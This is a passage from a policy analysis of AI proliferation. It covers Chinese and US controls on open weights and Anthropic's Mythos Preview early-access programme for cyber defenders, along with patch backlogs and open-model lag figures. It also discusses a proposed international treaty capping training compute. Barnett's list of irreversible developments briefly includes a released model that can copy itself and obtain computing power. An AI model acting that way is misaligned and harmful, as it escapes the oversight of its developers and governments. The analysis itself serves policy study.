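| Main concern | Foreign use of a model for hacking | Loss of core technology, and misuse |

The directive stopped people from using two models but did almost nothing to limit their ability to train one. The draft lets foreigners keep using Chinese models over the internet but gives Beijing some control over whether they receive the weights, which they could fine-tune or use as a free teacher model for distillation. The Chinese approach is therefore closer to what a government would do to limit the spread of training ability. Distillation would still be possible, since a foreign developer can collect answers from a hosted Chinese model.

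The Chinese government also has more power over open-weight models than the American government does, because companies in China make many of the strongest ones. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop a release, by legal or other means. The American government can stop an American company from serving foreigners or publishing a model, but it can only make it harder for a Chinese company to do either.

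Each government mainly wants to protect its own country's advantage, so neither set of controls limits what domestic developers may train. A Chinese company that Beijing bars from publishing a model's weights still has them and can keep improving the model. The Chinese draft might widen the gap between a few large developers and everyone else.

### If Chinese developers released less

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and nobody took their place, that lag would grow by about a month each month, reaching 16 to 19 months after a year, or somewhat less if people kept improving the old models through fine-tuning.

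This would affect small groups most, because they can now download a model years before they could afford to train a similar one. A company like Anysphere would have to start from an older model or pay for its own pre-training. Large developers would lose less, but they would miss the technical reports that Chinese companies often publish with their models, such as DeepSeek's report on R1.

Under the Chinese draft, a foreign company running DeepSeek-V4 on its own servers could keep using it indefinitely but would not get its successors. Foreign users of Fable 5, by contrast, lost access within hours. Being cut off from new models is still a serious prospect for countries that cannot train frontier models. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a possible shift in China's long support for open-weight models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares that support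 to Huawei's strategy in telecoms, with Chinese companies giving the weights away and selling the services around them. A company with this strategy could keep older models open and charge for access to its best one.

Chinese developers that withheld their weights would need more chips, because they would have to serve foreign customers themselves. The draft makes it easier for them to run computing centres abroad, but the American remote access rule makes it harder to equip those centres with advanced chips. Some developers might therefore press Beijing to keep approving open releases.

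Other countries could also replace the Chinese models. Republican committee chairs in the House want the United States to build more open-weight models, and Hess found that the White House reportedly exempts American ones from its voluntary safety review. If American developers replaced the missing Chinese models, foreign groups would still have strong weights to download and train, and Beijing would have given up its influence while barely delaying them. Beijing would have more reason to restrict dangerous releases if Washington did the same. The two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, which would be a sensible place to discuss a common limit.

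## Claude Mythos and early access for defenders

Controls on chips, methods and weights usually delay the spread of a dangerous ability without stopping it. Governments and companies can use the delay to protect people before the ability becomes widespread. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. It gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software and withheld the model from everyone else.

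### The argument for using the delay

The lead time of an ability is the time between the first model that has it and the point when many other developers can access it. Heim and Pilz call this interval a "critical period" in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* and expect it to be short. Cheaper training gives more developers access to each ability, but it also lets the largest spenders build better models, so they usually discover a dangerous ability first. They can then warn governments and use their stronger models to build defences before weaker models can do harm.

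This works only if the leading company notices the danger and tells someone. Heim and Pilz therefore want governments to study what would happen if the ability spread, and to set up ways for companies to share what they find. For abilities that strongly favour attackers, they advise governments to prepare to restrict access to computing power.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how society could also adapt to the spread of an AI ability. Adaptation here means taking the spread as given and reducing the harm it does, much as sea walls limit the damage from a warmer climate without cutting emissions. The paper divides adaptation into avoiding, defending against and remedying harm.

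Suppose a terrorist group plans to use AI to attack a power grid. Countries can avoid some attacks by agreeing to prosecute the attackers and by detecting intruders early. They can defend the grid by using AI to find and repair flaws in its software, so that an attack fails. They can remedy the harm from a successful attack with backup power for hospitals and practised plans for restarting the grid. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages, to gain time for such measures, and giving defenders better AI than attackers can get, both of which Anthropic did when it released Mythos Preview.

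### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Mythos Preview could find unknown vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

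Outside tests support the claim that the model was a large advance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result applies mainly to poorly protected ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen sets of tests and finds a major advance in writing exploits.

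### Who received access

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and began with about 50 partners. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. According to Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms*, Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. At the time, the company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Limits Release of New AI Model Over Cyber Concerns*.

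On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both then went offline for part of June because of the US export directive.

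### Finding flaws and fixing them

A flaw is fixed only when the people who maintain the software write a patch and users install it. In Anthropic's own search of open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, outside security firms check some of the possible flaws and write reports on the real ones. But Anthropic sends most of its reports directly to the maintainers, without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. The table compares the May count from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026), with the count Anthropic (2026) published in November. The number of possible flaws in May comes from Anthropic's own update, and the November figures include flaws found by other Claude models.

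| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

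The real backlog is probably less alarming than this. Anthropic may not count every patch, and not every reported flaw needs one. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck found that, among flaws assessed by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Of five flaws that Mythos Preview reported in the widely used program curl, only one was a real vulnerability. Garrity also found that Anthropic's detailed record listed 202 fixed flaws, while its summary gave 421.

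Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. It instead publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't altered the record but doesn't show whether the flaw is serious or even real.

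Companies have been much quicker to repair their own software. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Companies employ people who know the code and can change it without asking anyone, whereas volunteers maintain much open-source software. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The shortage of people to check reports and write patches suggests that Anthropic put too much of its initial support into finding flaws. The $100 million in free use it gave partners was 25 times its donations to open-source security, although partners can also use it to write patches. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support towards fixing flaws and getting the patches to users.

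### When other developers caught up

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival lasted about two weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI found it about as capable as Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Days after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected partners | 0 |
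| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 as a hosted model | 16 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with safeguards | 63 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, whose weights it plans to publish | 129 |

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 did not completely end the defenders' lead time, because their developers could still watch for misuse and block users. Attackers could use an open-weight model of the same ability without being monitored or blocked by its developer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was still far behind the leading American models at hacking, although it did not refuse to help with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

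GLM-5.3 came much closer. In Z.ai's results, it scored 84.5% on a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. It was weaker at exploiting them, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% on one test and completing 130 tasks to its 247 on another, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The House committees reported that by September, an American developer had judged Z.ai's newest open-weight model about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Open-weight models therefore took about four months to match Mythos Preview at finding flaws and probably five or more to match it at exploiting them.

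Z.ai reached this level without pre-training a new model. According to its model page, *GLM-5.3*, all of the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, and hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". So a developer that already has a good base model can shorten the lead time without the large pre-training run that chip controls are best at preventing.

The company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Maintainers take about two weeks to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so the delay could have helped with a few urgent repairs but not with thousands.

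### Measured lags between closed and open models

Researchers have measured how far open-weight models usually trail closed ones. The figures for overall ability come from Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. The figures for hacking come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and a one-line summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Measured by | Period or date | Ability | Lag |
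|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI | Open models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when no closed model was clearly better. It then averaged the intervals between the two dates. This standard is generous because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in only 5% of recalculations from resampled test results. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months.

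The actual lag may be longer than six months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, using 17 tests in total. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves.

AISI gave each model 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used few networks. AISI also did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated how far they lag. All of these closed models came before Mythos Preview, so the study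 does not show how long open models take to match an unusually large advance.

The followers were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker who waits for an open model may therefore get many more attempts for the same money.

### How long a defence takes

Early access prevents harm only if defenders finish before attackers get the ability:

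T(find) + T(report) + T(fix) + T(install) < L

Here L is the lead time, and each T is the time one step takes. Anthropic reports that writing a patch for a serious software flaw takes two weeks on average. The industry usually gives users about 45 more days to install the patch before publishing the details. The total is about two months, which fits within a lead time of four to seven months. But the two-week average covers only flaws that maintainers had patched within the programme's first six weeks, and most reported flaws were still unpatched at that point.

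A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could create working exploits, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Software makers therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Some old devices never receive updates, so their owners have to disconnect or replace them.

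Biological defences take much longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December, which was exceptionally fast. Vaccinating half the world's people took about another year. Vaccine makers have to know which pathogen to target, and factories have to produce billions of doses, whereas a software patch costs almost nothing to copy.

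Suppose an ability has a lead time of six months, but the defence takes two years. Restrictions would have to add 18 months. If the compute needed for the ability falls threefold a year, the restrictions would have to cut followers' compute by a factor of about 3^1.5, or five. If it falls tenfold a year, the factor is about 32. Even restrictions that tight would fail if anyone published the weights of a model with the ability. Governments would do better to begin with defences that work against many pathogens, such as stockpiling masks, improving ventilation and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They can start on these before any model becomes dangerous.

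### Favoured companies and harms without a defence

Early access favours whoever the developer chooses. Some of the world's richest companies could protect their products with Mythos Preview while smaller competitors waited. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had joined by June. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in whom it chooses, since its partners eventually become paying customers.

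Anthropic's choice is easier to defend where the partners maintain widely used software, because a patch to Linux also protects users outside Glasswing. Giving these partners early access does much less for a hospital with its own unusual software. Admitting everyone would defeat the purpose, since each new participant is another chance for the model to reach an attacker. Anthropic could make the programme fairer by publishing its selection criteria, letting an independent body apply them and reserving places for small maintainers.

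Early access helps little when no adequate defence exists. If a model could help someone design a pathogen that spreads faster than people can be vaccinated, giving hospitals the same model would not protect their patients in time. Measures such as spare hospital capacity could reduce deaths but not prevent the outbreak. A developer whose model has such an ability should warn the government privately and withhold both the weights and unrestricted access, even if rivals may reach the same ability within months. The government would then have to persuade those rivals, including foreign ones, to restrict their models too.

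## A proposed treaty to cap training and restrict research

A government that wants foreign developers to restrict a dangerous model needs an agreement with other governments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at MIRI, is the most complete proposal so far. It contains 15 draft articles with a commentary on each.

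The proposed treaty is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to control it. Its proponents fear that superintelligence could otherwise cause human extinction. The treaty would also limit the spread of training ability more than any existing measure, because it would stop the leading developers as well as those who follow them.

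### The terms

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. The two countries would be the first members of the coalition's Executive Council, which would oversee a technical body that coordinates inspections. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

| Activity | Rule | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors at registered data centres |
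| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | The same |
| Training above 10²² FLOP but below these limits | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Inspectors review the code, data and resulting model |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free | None |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Only in registered facilities | Sales records, power use, intelligence, visits |
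| Research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | Banned or supervised | Interviews, auditors, whistleblowers |

A training run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, assuming chips cost two dollars an hour and run at the speed Meta achieved. Training GPT-3 would be legal under supervision, training Olmo 3 32B would slightly exceed the limit, and GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 940 times the limit. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training produces a dangerous ability, and better methods will make models of a given size more capable.

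The lower limit for older models would stop developers from continuing to improve a powerful existing model. Cursor's Composer 2, which used about three times as much compute as the Kimi model it started from, would have been far over the limit. But DeepSeek taught an ordinary open-weight model to reason with about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a quarter of the amount at which supervision begins. Distillation on this scale would therefore remain legal, although the developers who rely on it would gain less once the leading developers stopped producing stronger models to distill from. The limit also applies to each training run separately, so negotiators would have to decide whether several runs on the same model count together.

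Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. At the optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A cluster also has to be in a registered facility if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. That limit is too low to adjust every weight of gpt-oss-120b in the usual way, or even to run a compressed copy of Kimi K3. Owners could keep larger clusters and use them remotely for permitted work.

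### How states would check on each other

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into registered facilities and give the technical body a list of them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate foreign data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find these small clusters, each government would have to search its own territory while foreign inspectors watched.

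A country that hid 1,000 H100s and ran them at the speed Meta achieved could break the agreement's 10²⁴ limit in about a month, but would need about 75 years to match GPT-6 Astra's training run. The checks are therefore much better at preventing another frontier run than at enforcing that limit.

New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a registered site, and the technical body would have to approve every later transfer. The Executive Council could also limit how many chips the world produces each year, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement.

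At registered sites, inspectors would have to tell training from inference. Training normally needs much faster connections between chips, so inspectors could require slow cables, though methods for training over the internet have already made this safeguard less reliable. They could also measure power use, install cameras and repeat some of the declared work to check that the results match. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chips that securely report their own use would help, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ones that could resist a capable government.

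Research leaves less physical evidence than training does. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview such people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Anyone who reported a violation could claim asylum abroad. Inspectors would also compare the code of supervised training runs with a list of approved techniques, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done banned research.

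Any member state could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. These two countries have the most chips and experts, so they are the best able to cheat. Scher and colleagues expect each to rely heavily on its own intelligence services, but a government that suspected a secret project would have no guaranteed way to inspect it.

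### Why the caps need limits on research

A cap on training compute limits models' abilities only as long as training methods stay the same. The formula for a follower's wait, t = log R / log g, also gives the time until a model that now takes R times the permitted compute becomes legal to train. The table applies this formula to GPT-6 Astra. The last column shows how soon the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip to keep the same abilities out of reach of unregistered clusters.

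| Fall in compute per year | Astra's ability fits under the 10²⁴ ban | It needs no supervision (10²² FLOP) | The 16-chip limit must fall to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.2 years | 10.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 5 years | 1.2 years |
| 60 times | 20 months | 2.8 years | 8 months |

Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both impractical and wrong. They also worry about sudden advances. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, in which case counting chips would reveal little.

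The agreement would therefore ban or supervise research into better training methods, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient chips. It would also prohibit funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue.

Progress would probably slow under a cap even without these bans. Developers couldn't test ideas in large runs, and they would have less reason to pay for research. If many past gains depended on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, new methods would also help small runs less. Progress under a treaty may be slower than the rates in the table, so limits on compute alone might be enough for a halt of two or three years. But Scher and colleagues want to be able to halt development for decades, and over that time even slow progress would make a fixed cap ineffective.

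AI systems that do research are a newer problem. The agreement leaves inference on existing models largely unrestricted because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to speed up AI research much. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved more efficient than human experts at choosing experiments in the TasteVal experiment. If such a model can find better training methods, interviewing researchers won't reveal everything, and inspectors would also have to watch how people use existing models.

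### Fifteen ways to lose control

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes 15 developments that could make such restrictions impossible before governments decide they want them. Barnett, who helped write the draft agreement, sorts the developments into four groups and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
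| Control of chips | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners evade monitoring |
| Effectiveness of training limits | Better algorithms; new approaches and more use of inference | Distributed training; failure of research limits | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can copy itself and obtain computing power | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; a changed balance of power | Company lobbying; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

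Barnett considers five developments almost impossible to reverse, and all five involve knowledge or weights, which people can copy. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, so a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that no copy survived.

Barnett's broad definition of a dangerous model includes models that could substantially help to develop a harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. Some existing models may qualify, and Barnett accepts that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. This is a reason to act early, but it also means that nobody can be sure that point hasn't already passed.

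Barnett recommends taking steps now that cost far less than a halt. Governments could locate existing chips, require new ones to confirm their location before they work, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could keep chip production concentrated by restricting exports of manufacturing equipment, and fund research into monitoring. Developers would have to report their models' abilities, their chip stocks and any serious incidents. The United States and China could tell each other where their large data centres are.

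Most of these steps would be useful even if no treaty followed, because they would help enforce export controls and give earlier warning of dangerous abilities. Steering small users towards rented chips is the most questionable step, since it would give a few cloud companies more power over who can train a model.

### Costs and dangers of the agreement

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, while the rest gave a lower figure. But reducing the risk of extinction by even one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average. The exact probability therefore matters less than whether the agreement would reduce the risk, given that states might cheat or fight over it.

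The benefits people would give up are also uncertain. Existing models and specialised systems would remain, and the technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology. But better general-purpose models might contribute much more to science and medicine, and a halt of several decades would deny any such benefits to people alive now.

The research limits would restrict ordinary academic work. A lecturer could break the rules by teaching a prohibited method, and the technical body could widen the restrictions immediately for 30 days. In the United States, such bans would probably conflict with free speech protections. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development could concentrate far more power in the few people who control a superintelligence. This is a reasonable answer for people who expect superintelligence soon, but it gives others little reason to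 accept a register of researchers.

The most dangerous part of the treaty is its enforcement, because a member could use cyberattacks or military force to stop a prohibited project after trying sanctions and diplomacy, even in a country that never joined. The agreement presumes that anyone who trains above its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $2.8 million, could therefore help to justify an attack. Any attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, but the Executive Council would review it only afterwards. A threat to attack the United States or China would either not be credible or risk a war between nuclear powers.

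Smaller countries would have further reason for distrust. The Executive Council could amend the agreement without their consent, and a country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

### The nuclear comparison

Scher and colleagues model much of the agreement on nuclear treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor more than 700 facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to intrusive inspections despite deep mistrust. These examples show that rivals can monitor sensitive sites when both want an agreement.

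The comparison with nuclear treaties is weaker when it comes to what must be monitored. Physics largely determines how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. A trained model, unlike a bomb, can also be copied over the internet. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, while the AI agreement would ban research that may be even harder to detect.

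India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which withdrew from the main nuclear non-proliferation treaty, have all acquired nuclear weapons outside it. Most governments still consider the treaty worthwhile because many more countries might otherwise have acquired them. An AI treaty with a similar record could usefully slow the spread of hacking or biological abilities. But it would fail at Scher and colleagues' main purpose, because they think a single superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

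### A narrower plan for non-proliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a less restrictive approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Its non-proliferation part aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, developers would protect their models' weights from theft, and safeguards would stop users from getting dangerous help.

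The plan has no general cap on training, so the leading countries could keep developing AI. They would also share an interest in keeping it from terrorists, which makes cooperation more likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that countries would honour a voluntary halt, since their armed forces want many of the abilities that would trigger one. But if research is unrestricted, the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model would keep falling. Tracking chips and protecting weights would then delay small groups from gaining the ability to train one, which would allow time to build defences, but would not stop them permanently.

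Their strategy also relies on threats, because they expect rival powers to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects. The MIRI agreement at least gives states a numerical limit to observe, whereas states would find it harder to recognise a bid for dominance and easier to accuse a rival of making one.

### Political support in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement had 1,324 signatures by 2 August,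 according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

The public may be more willing to slow down. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but they might not support inspections by Chinese officials or a ban on research.

In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His proposal is much closer to the early stages that Scher and colleagues describe, in which states share information and build trust, than to a cap on training. The American approach is looser still. In September,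 several technology executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest that the United States could begin with domestic rules and later extend them through an international agreement. They argue that the domestic rules would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill and fewer new methods to steal. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped. China might take longer with less to copy, but American negotiators would probably still have only months to persuade it to accept similar limits.
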